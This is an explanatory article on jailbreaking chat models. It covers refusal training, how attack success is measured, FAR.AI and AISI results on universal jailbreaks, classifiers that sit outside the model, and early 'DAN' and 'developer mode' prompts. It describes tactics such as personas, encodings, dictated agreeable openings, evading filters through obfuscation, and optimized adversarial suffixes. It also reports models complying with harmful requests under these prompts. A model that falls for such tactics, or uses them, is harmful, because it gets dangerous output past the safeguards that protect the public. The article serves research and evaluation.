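# Mode switching and universal jailbreaks in language models

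## How chat models are trained to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model do what its safety training or safeguards exist to prevent. A model may refuse a dangerous question asked plainly, but answer it when the user presents it as part of a game, encodes it, or puts a long preamble before it. Some jailbreaks get an answer to only one harmful request, while those that researchers call universal work on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned. A few universal jailbreaks seem to make a chat model willing to follow almost any instruction, as if it had lost its safety training. Whether that impression is right depends partly on how chat models learn to refuse and on what can change in them during a conversation.

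### From predicting text to declining requests

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers split a large body of writing, much of it from the internet, into tokens (words or pieces of words). They then adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since both patterns occur in its data.

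Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), illustrates the usual steps with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. In supervised fine-tuning, people write a fairly small set of ideal assistant replies, and the developer trains the model to predict them. People also compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which reply they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model's weights so that the reward model scores its replies highly.

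Models learn to give refusals, replies that decline a request, through the same process. During supervised fine-tuning, the developer mixes in some harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Few such examples are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, and the model gave safe replies to roughly 95% of harmful prompts.

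It is less clear what the model learns from those examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split training refusals into the stock sentence that declines and the explanation that follows it. Training on the stock sentence made models rely on superficial cues, so they struggled to tell a question about shooting a person from one about shooting a photograph. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals of harmless questions at a similar level of safety. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse, using three different training methods, and found that the method changed how each model computed a refusal. A finding about refusal in one chat model may therefore not hold in a model trained differently.

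### What can change during a conversation

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it reads the context, meaning all the text before the next token: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and whatever it has already written of the current one. From this it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. For a context $x$ and a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens,

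$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply that already exists at step $t$. Training on refusals raises this probability for refusing replies to harmful requests. It rarely raises it to one, and because the software usually draws tokens partly at random, the same request can meet a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

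The weights $\theta$ stay the same throughout a conversation and from one user to the next. Changing them takes more training, so NIST lists the ability to modify a model's parameters separately from the ability to send it messages. A successful jailbreak therefore changes the context and what the model computes from it, but not the weights.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Each layer turns one long list of numbers per token into another, and these lists hold information about the reply to come. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a linear classifier, little more than a weighted sum with a cut-off, to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse a harmful request. The training set paired refusals of harmful prompts with responses to harmless ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to detect harmful subject matter.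 Still, the method is a fair example of what researchers in this field mean by "looking inside" a model.

Serving software often stores the activations of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. These activations can be recomputed from the same text and weights, so storing them adds no hidden memory. Products that carry information about a user across chats typically do so by putting saved text back into the context. Any state that a jailbreak creates must therefore lie in the context and the activations computed from it, and clearing the context removes that state.

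### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak. An attacker wants an on-topic response to a prompt $P$ that the model is trained to refuse, and submits a modified prompt $P'$ instead. In this definition, the attacker has access only to the chat window, and cannot see the weights or edit the system prompt or message history. The term now also covers attacks through long conversations and attacks on the filters that many developers run around the model, though an attack that only hides a request from a filter may not change the model's own behaviour.

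Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. In the standard case, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document, and a model working for someone else reads and follows them. NIST attributes this to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. The user is often the victim of prompt injection but is usually the attacker in a jailbreak. The terms overlap because NIST also describes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own instructions override the developer's, and those instructions can include a jailbreak. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and he faulted an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* for classing one under the other.

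Retraining is even less like a jailbreak. Someone who has a model's weights, or access to a developer's fine-tuning service, can train the model not to refuse. This produces a different model, which refuses less in every conversation without any special input. NIST also describes a hybrid of the two, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that a word or phrase later acts as a universal jailbreak for anyone who types it. Such a model has something like a real switch, because somebody trained it in. The puzzle concerns ordinary chat models, whose developers did not train in a switch.

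### Two explanations for why refusals fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, and most later writing on jailbreaks starts from them.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an input can make these aims conflict. Suppose a developer trains a reading assistant never to reveal how a novel ends. A student asks for a table summarising every chapter and insists that no row be left empty. If the assistant leaves the last row blank, it disobeys the student, and if it fills the row in, it gives away the ending. Its training pushes it towards both responses, and the more forcefully the student demands a complete table, the more likely the assistant is to reveal the ending.

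The other cause is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Suppose the same assistant learned its rule only from examples in English. Pretraining taught it to read Welsh, but no example applied the rule to Welsh questions, so when a user asks in Welsh, the assistant explains who did it.

The experiments behind this account are dated, since they used models from early 2023, but they were well designed. Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests, and labelled the replies by hand. A competing-objectives attack that dictated an agreeable opening for the reply got an on-topic answer from GPT-4 on 22% of the requests. When the researchers replaced that opening with a neutral greeting, the figure fell to 6%. Their explanation is that the model writes one token at a time,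 and eager agreement seldom leads straight into a refusal in pretraining data, so once the agreement is in the context, an answer is more likely to follow.

To test mismatched generalization, they sent requests in a standard computer encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. GPT-4 could read the encoding, which made it vulnerable, and it answered 34% of the requests.

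Wei and colleagues offered this account as a hypothesis. Because the models were proprietary, they could confirm it only indirectly, from the models' behaviour. Three years later, its status has changed little. NIST sorts hand-made jailbreaks under its two headings, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) aims to test mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model can withstand one at a time. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account "a prominent hypothesis" and adds that the specific reasons for failure are still not understood well enough.

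Neither cause requires a change in the model's general conduct. A single question in an unfamiliar form can get past safety training, and the model may still refuse the next question if it is in plain English. Competing objectives are more ambiguous, because an instruction that outweighs safety training for one reply stays in the context. It could keep outweighing that training in every later reply, or its influence could fade as more text is added.

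### Counting successes

Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the model's reply as harmful compliance. The judge can be a person, but most studies now use software because they produce thousands of replies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that this percentage combines, the criterion of success that people care about and the judge's often poor approximation of it.

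Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, traces how the judges developed. Early studies searched the reply for stock refusal phrases and counted a success if they found none. Others reused classifiers for toxic language, which can flag an insult that answers nothing and pass a politely worded set of dangerous instructions. Later work mostly hands the request and the reply to a second language model and asks for a verdict, sometimes with a detailed rubric. The rubric of Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, is a good example:

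$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The judging model sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates how specific and convincing the reply is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but gives no useful information scores about as low as a refusal.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters. One of the study's eight attacks translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. Across 50 requests and three small open models, this attack had the highest success rate of the eight under phrase matching, at 96.0%, and the lowest under a judge following the rubric of Souly and colleagues, at 2.7%. The researchers then read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English,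 apparently because the model took translation to be its task. A phrase matcher counts such a reply as a jailbreak because it contains no apology. The study is small and claims no statistical significance, and nobody had validated its rubric judge for this setting, but the 93-point gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

Comparisons with human raters lead to the same conclusion. In 2024, Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 replies and found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the replies by an average of 0.484, while their rubric overrated them by 0.012. Mu checked six recent judges against human labels. On the more varied of two datasets, the best judge still passed 5.8% of the replies that people had marked as failures, so an attack that never works could appear to succeed about 6% of the time. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a study of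 training methods, still uses phrase matching, identifying refusals by their opening words. The choice of judge also matters in longer conversations, where a model may decline the final request after giving useful information earlier. When *MT-JailBench* (2026) counted a success only if three judges agreed, success rates fell most for methods whose original judges had been permissive.

Allowing more attempts also inflates the success rate. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, that chance reaches about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 100 times without a jailbreak, and the rubric judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An attack allowed many tries may therefore appear to have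 broken a model's refusals when its success is mostly due to repeated sampling.

Even with a strict judge and a single try per request, an attack success rate usually doesn't show whether a jailbreak defeats one refusal at a time or changes how the model treats every later request. This is because each harmful request is usually treated as a separate trial. A method could score 90% by overcoming each refusal separately, using its full text each time, or by putting the model into a condition in which it rarely refuses whatever the user asks next.

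## What makes a jailbreak universal, and which current models have them

The word "universal" can refer to several kinds of breadth, and a jailbreak that is broad in one way may be narrow in another.

### Four kinds of breadth

In the basic sense, a jailbreak is universal if it works on many different requests within one domain, such as cybercrime. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* uses the word this way, for jailbreaks that consistently get through safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries.

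Breadth across domains is harder to achieve. The same method may work on requests about breaking into computers and fail on requests about pathogens.

Breadth across models is usually called transfer: an attacker develops a jailbreak on one model and it also succeeds on another. A jailbreak can be universal on one model without transferring at all, and a trick that wins a single forbidden answer can transfer widely. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN scores the two separately before adding them up. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the formula is

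$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.30\,S + 0.30\,F)$$

where $V$ is the share of vendors affected, $M$ the share of models, $S$ the share of subjects the tactic can cover, and $F$ the average fidelity of the output. With $F$ at 80%, a tactic that works on every vendor and model but cannot move to a second subject scores 6.4. A tactic that covers every subject, but only on one model in ten and one vendor in five, scores 6.05. The totals are close even though the tactics have opposite strengths.

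A jailbreak has breadth across turns if it keeps working as a conversation goes on. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies described universal jailbreaks as ones that let users carry out harmful processes needing many interactions with the model. A user could do that by applying the method again at every step, or by applying it once and then making later requests without it. Only in the second case would the first success have changed how the model treats later requests. Results from single-message attacks also don't reliably predict results in longer conversations. When Cisco tested 15 models, switching to attacks over several turns raised the success rate by more than 54 percentage points on two of them and lowered it on three others.

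All four kinds of breadth are properties of a single method. A team that tries many methods may find that at least one of them works on every request in its test set, even if no method works on more than one request.

### Measuring one method

Let $s(m,r)$ be 1 if a judge counts the model's reply as harmful compliance when someone uses method $m$ with request $r$, and 0 otherwise. For a set $D$ of requests from one domain, the measure of universality is the share on which the method succeeds:

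$$U_D(m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D} s(m,r)$$

For a collection $M$ of methods, the corresponding figure is the share of requests on which at least one method succeeds:

$$C_D(M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D} \max_{m \in M} s(m,r)$$

The collection's success rate is at least as high as that of its best method, and it can be far higher. If 40 methods each succeed on a different one of 40 requests, the collection covers 100% of the requests and each method covers 2.5%. This difference may not matter to somebody with one harmful goal, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking whether a jailbreak puts the model into a mode, a condition that changes its replies to many unrelated requests at once. A collection can reach 100% even if each method defeats a single refusal in a way unrelated to the others.

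FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counts a method as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. In a test with five domains of 40 requests each, a method that succeeds on 31 chemistry requests and none elsewhere would count as universal, because its success rate in chemistry is 77.5%. Its success rate across all 200 requests would be only 15.5%. A method that succeeds on 24 requests in every domain would not count, because its success rate is 60% both overall and in each domain.

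The threshold therefore favors reliability in one domain over moderate success in all five. That suits FAR.AI's purpose, since a person trying to build a weapon needs many dependable answers about one subject. A researcher looking for a general change in the model's behavior would probably be more interested in a method that works moderately well in all five domains.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The largest public comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which FAR.AI released in July. The team collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the other 44 add something to it, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The techniques combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer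 (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

Timm and colleagues ran all 1,500 attacks on each of four models. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests per domain. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so for each model and domain, an attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests and then on at least 12 of 24 before the team tried it on all 72. They give the success threshold for the full 72 as "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another, so it is unclear whether an attack with 54 successes, exactly 75%, meets it.

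| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

On the two weaker models, expert attacks were universal far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer reused supporting techniques that had worked well before, so the 385 expert successes on Grok aren't all separate discoveries.

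Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, while many more of the expert ones worked in three or more. Neither pool contained a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, although the expert pool had ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested.

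The cost figures need some care too. The $58 is an average, the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs only one, works through candidates in random order, and must confirm that a promising candidate is reliable. Roughly,

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried}$$

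with an upward correction when the successful attacks are near-duplicates of one another. On this calculation, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581, leaving out biology, where the random search found none for either model. The $14,200 bound for the other two models comes from the same calculation, so these are the fairer figures to compare it with. They narrow the gap, but it remains very large. All of them cover only the price of using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

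The judge's errors probably make the counts too low. Timm and colleagues used three automated evaluators and counted a reply as a success only when all three marked it as one. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, this combined judge wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every method, a method would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. These error rates are themselves slightly too low, because the team re-examined only the replies on which the judge and the first human labels disagreed. The miss rate for the strongest models is unknown, because the human check used their predecessors and its final labels included no true successes from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

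There is less evidence about newer models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is a developer's claim about its own product. The security company F5 (2026) placed Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its security index when it added the model in August, while F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists a newer version, Grok 4.7, in third place. F5's index doesn't measure universality, but the change suggests that FAR.AI's counts for Grok 4.5 may not apply to its successors.

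### When a search finds nothing

An empty result limits how common universal jailbreaks can be among the attacks that somebody tried. Suppose a share $q$ of all FAR.AI's possible combinations were universal against some model. The chance that 1,000 random draws would miss every one of them is

$$(1-q)^{1000}$$

and this is still about 5% when $q$ is 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000 attacks. A random search that finds nothing is therefore compatible with a very large number of universal jailbreaks, provided they are thinly spread. The 500 expert attacks add evidence that this arithmetic leaves out, since expertise raised the success rate so sharply on the weaker models and still found nothing on the stronger ones.

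The search also excluded methods that repeatedly query a model and change the attack according to its replies. Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance, including its follow-up messages. They note that the excluded methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but cost much more to run. One of these methods came from the UK's AISI, which introduced it in February 2026 as an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

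Whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends heavily on how they search. The Decoder reported that AISI's researchers needed six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it worked on all malicious cyber requests. FAR.AI ran its 1,500 attacks on the same model about two months later and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, but the difference in methods is enough to explain the discrepancy.

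AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before OpenAI launched it in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the launch safeguards as the company's most robust yet. AISI's findings reached the public through this system card, and the institute's blog has no post about them. According to the summary in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools to look for vulnerabilities and develop exploits, and they did not appear to reduce its scores on public tests of offensive security skill.

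AISI's skilled testers found universal jailbreaks in the pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had extensive grey-box access, meaning more information about the system, or more access to it, than an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks they reported and put mitigations in place. FAR.AI tried a large set of low-effort, prepared attacks in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreak. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because FAR.AI tested the version released after AISI's tests.

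The evidence suggests that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had many universal jailbreaks in July 2026, that GPT-5.5 had at least one when AISI tested it, and that GPT-5.6 had several before OpenAI mitigated them. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 and found none, which shows that the model resists common attacks but doesn't rule out rarer ones. There is some reason to doubt any claim of complete resistance, because Davies's team had broken every system it tested, although the time needed had risen from minutes to hours.

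### Classifiers outside the model

FAR.AI and AISI usually attack a chat model together with the filters around it. A prominent example of these filters is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic presented in 2025 as a defence against universal jailbreaks.

The "constitution" in the name is a set of written rules about which content is permitted and which is restricted. According to the paper, as quoted by Willison in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Anthropic's researchers used the constitution to help generate synthetic training examples, expanded these with altered versions, added harmless data, and trained classifiers on the result. To cover a new threat, they can revise the constitution and generate new examples. The work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The system checks both the user's messages and the model's replies. It estimates how harmful a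 reply is at each token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic held a two-month exercise in which participants tried to break the system. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the company reported that the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. This average doesn't show whether any universal jailbreak still worked. The roughly 440 prompts that succeeded could come from many methods that each work occasionally or from a few that work on almost every request.

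A separate classifier need not share the state of the model it guards, because it has its own weights and activations and a different task. The chat model continues its context, so if the context sets up a character who answers every question, the most plausible continuation may be another answer. The classifier only labels the text, so wording that changes the chat model's behavior may not change the classifier's label. A classifier that checks replies can also catch a harmful answer regardless of what led the model to write it. However, Timm and colleagues warn that obfuscation or indirect phrasing can often get past filters that read only text.

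Other monitors are less separate from the model they guard. Timm and colleagues describe classifiers that read the model's activations, and they cite Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's 2026 successor to the original system, in support of this approach. They argue that such monitors can be harder to bypass because they are tied to the model's processing of the reply. But a jailbreak that altered the model's internal state might also alter what the monitor reads, a weakness that a text classifier with its own weights doesn't have.

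Layered defences complicate any inference from a success rate to the condition of the chat model. For a single attempt,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filters miss} \mid \text{model complies})$$

Suppose a jailbreak makes the chat model comply with 95% of harmful requests, and the filters miss 5% of the resulting answers. The measured success rate is then 4.75%, far below FAR.AI's threshold, although the model behind the filters rarely refuses. Anthropic's 2025 figures fit this pattern. If the underlying model behaved the same with and without the classifiers, it still complied 86% of the time, and the classifiers blocked about 95% of the successful attacks. FAR.AI tested whole systems through their developers' public interfaces, so its zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show how often the chat models themselves refused.

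### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 made the difference between a universal and a narrow jailbreak politically important. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said that in practice the order forced it to disable both models for every customer.

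In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said the order gave no specific details, but that the company understood that the government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which identified a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. It called the technique "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

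Reporting in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison, supports the view that a reported jailbreak led to the order, but raises doubts about whether it was a jailbreak. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the White House's report on the incident, told the magazine that Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but then agreed to repair it, and that the testers carried out further steps by hand. She considered this the model "working as intended", since repairing flaws is ordinary defensive work. Axios, also quoted by Willison, attributed the suspension partly to personality clashes.

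Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the government was concerned because researchers at Amazon had allegedly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, an ability that would threaten national security in the wrong hands. That concern doesn't depend on the jailbreak being universal, because a narrow method could be dangerous if it unlocked a sufficiently dangerous capability. Even a method that worked on every request could be nearly harmless if the model knew nothing useful. The demonstration covered only a few known flaws, which is far too few to establish success across a domain, so it isn't evidence that Fable 5 had a universal jailbreak.

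The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to F5, Anthropic had added a classifier that detects prompts aimed at finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the disputed technique in more than 99% of tests but also flagged some legitimate programming requests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after its return, so the results for cyber requests probably reflect both the added classifier and the model's training.

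### Rating a jailbreak's scope

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it also published a draft scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a similar proposal, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

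The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four measures, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Scope is the closest to universality. A jailbreak gets 0 for scope if it works for only one specific action or target and nobody can adapt it to another. It gets 3 if, without specific redesign, it makes the model do work in at least two entirely unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

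As Tom's Hardware describes it, a scope score of 3 requires no minimum success rate, unlike FAR.AI's measure. A method that worked on one request in ten in two unrelated categories could earn a 3 but fall far short of FAR.AI's 75%. A method that worked on every request to write malware and on nothing else would be universal for a test set of only such requests, but would not earn a 3.

The forum treats capability gain as the most important of the four, and that score limits how far the others can raise or lower the final rating. A jailbreak gets 0 for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what existing models or tools provide. According to Anthropic, other public models could match the Fable 5 technique unaided, which would give it a score of 0. The government evidently judged the danger differently, and a shared scale alone would not have settled a disagreement about what the technique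 could do.

The framework and FAR.AI's measure both define universality by outcomes, regardless of how a jailbreak works inside the model. A disguise that defeats each refusal separately could pass FAR.AI's threshold, while a persona that loosened the model's behavior in general might fall short of it by getting answers to only 60% of requests in each domain. Evidence that a jailbreak switches the model into a different mode must therefore come from other tests, such as whether the same text also changes the model's replies to unrelated, undisguised requests.

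## How universal jailbreaks were found and what their finders said they did

Users were the first to write about chat models as having an unsafe "mode", and they used the word as part of the jailbreak itself. Researchers and companies later used it to describe the effects of their own attacks. Their experiments measured how often a model gave harmful replies, but did not establish whether the model's overall state had changed.

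### Prompts that announced a mode

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, users had found several ways past its safeguards by the end of the day. About a week later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, collected these methods and reported the results of trying them again. Under the heading "Mode Changes", it describes telling ChatGPT to switch to being unsafe. This worked on 4 December, but by the time the post was written, ChatGPT answered that it could not enter any mode other than its default one. The post calls this answer a lie and lists the method as only partially patched.

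Neither of ChatGPT's responses is good evidence about modes. Pretraining data contain plenty of text about devices with special modes, so a model can write a plausible continuation after someone announces that one is on. Further training can just as easily teach it to write that it has no such mode. The user who wrote the prompt supplied the name, and a change in the replies doesn't show that the name describes anything in the model.

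The best-known early prompt used a character instead of a setting. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes how users told ChatGPT that it was a different AI model called DAN, short for "do anything now", which did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. They used the character to get ChatGPT to produce slurs and conspiracy theories.

Wei and colleagues explained DAN as a prompt that exploits competing objectives, without supposing any special mode. In their account, the prompt gives the model a dense set of instructions about playing the character, and training to follow instructions favours obeying them. It also asks the model to open each reply with the character's name, which makes text in the character's voice more likely to follow. They offered this as an interpretation and did not test DAN's parts separately to confirm it.

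### What the shared prompts contained

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They classed 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' tags. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. Most of the writers seem to have been amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once.

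To find families of prompts, the researchers compared every pair character by character and linked those that were more than half alike. This produced 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts. A group they named "Basic" contained DAN and its close variants, and its first prompt appeared on 8 January 2023. The "Advanced" group appeared a month later. Its writers claimed that ChatGPT had a developer mode and that the mode was on, and six of the group's ten most distinctive terms contain the word "mode". These prompts were more than twice as long as the "Basic" ones because their writers combined this claim with other tactics.

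Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from one website by tactic. The tactics overlapped heavily, and all but two of the prompts involved some pretending, which means giving the model a role or placing the question inside a fiction. Five shifted the model's attention to another task, such as translating a text or predicting what a program would print. Fourteen used what the researchers called privilege escalation, claiming to lift the restrictions outright. Some of these invoked a "sudo mode", named after the command that, on many computers, gives a user administrator's rights.

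The team combined each prompt with 40 questions on eight subjects that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5 and to GPT-4 and judged the replies by hand. ChatGPT had no restrictions on two of the subjects, political campaigning and government decisions, so every attempt on them succeeded. The last column below excludes those two subjects, using Liu and colleagues' own counts.

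| Tactic | Success on all eight subjects | Success on the six restricted subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a jailbreak (escalation) | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Invoking a superior model (escalation) | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment (pretending) | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Character role play (pretending) | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| "Sudo mode" (escalation) | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Program execution (attention shifting) | 69.0% | 58.7% |

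Announcing a mode worked slightly less well than playing a character. The exact ranking is not very reliable because, judging by the number of attempts, several tactics, including "sudo mode", had only one or two prompts each.

Liu and colleagues also contrasted a "normal mode" with a "jailbreak mode", but these were labels for two example conversations, one without a jailbreak prompt and one with it. They made a stronger claim about privilege escalation, saying that once it succeeds, an attacker can ask the forbidden question "without further impediment". Their experiment could not test this because they put the full jailbreak prompt around every question and never followed up with a question without it.

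### How well the shared prompts worked, and for how long

Shen and colleagues ran a larger test, combining five prompts from each of the 11 big groups with 390 questions on 13 subjects and repeating each combination five times. On GPT-4, the average success rate was 68.5%, compared with 44.2% for the same questions asked plainly. The plain rate is high because the set included requests for legal and financial advice, which GPT-4 mostly answered without a jailbreak. On illegal activity, where it refused plain requests, the rate rose from 1.3% to 54.4%.

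The best prompts did far better than the average, with five of the 55 succeeding more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across all 13 subjects. These five were universal by almost any standard, and amateurs had found them without access to either model's weights.

Some jailbreak prompts made the models less compliant on easy subjects. GPT-4 answered 97.3% of plain requests about political lobbying but only 91.0% of those that came with a jailbreak. In one case the researchers describe, GPT-3.5 would write a series of campaign emails when asked directly but declined under a role-play prompt, on the grounds that the task had nothing to do with its character's purpose. They attribute this to poor prompt design. The refusal also fits poorly with the idea that such prompts make a model follow any instruction, and is easier to explain if the model was writing what the character would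 write. One anecdote isn't enough to show which idea is right, but a test using only forbidden requests would have missed this case.

OpenAI's countermeasures also provide some evidence. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Questions asked without a jailbreak prompt succeeded about 41% of the time on all three versions, so by November adding a jailbreak prompt lowered the success rate. The November model even refused to do a simple sum when the question came with one of the failed prompts.

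This looks like a safeguard that recognized the prompts themselves, which the researchers suspected OpenAI had added without announcing it. Better judgment of harmful requests would not explain why the model refused arithmetic. When the researchers added typos to 10% of the words, the success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI had apparently blocked familiar wordings without fixing the underlying weakness.

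### One string for many requests

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues used automated search instead of human ingenuity to find jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They looked for a single string of tokens that a user could add to any harmful request to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They targeted the beginning of the reply because the harmful answer itself is different for each request.

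Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be harmful requests, and let $a_j$ be an opening phrase that agrees to request $x_j$ and restates it. The aim is to find the string $s$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log P(a_j \mid x_j, s)$$

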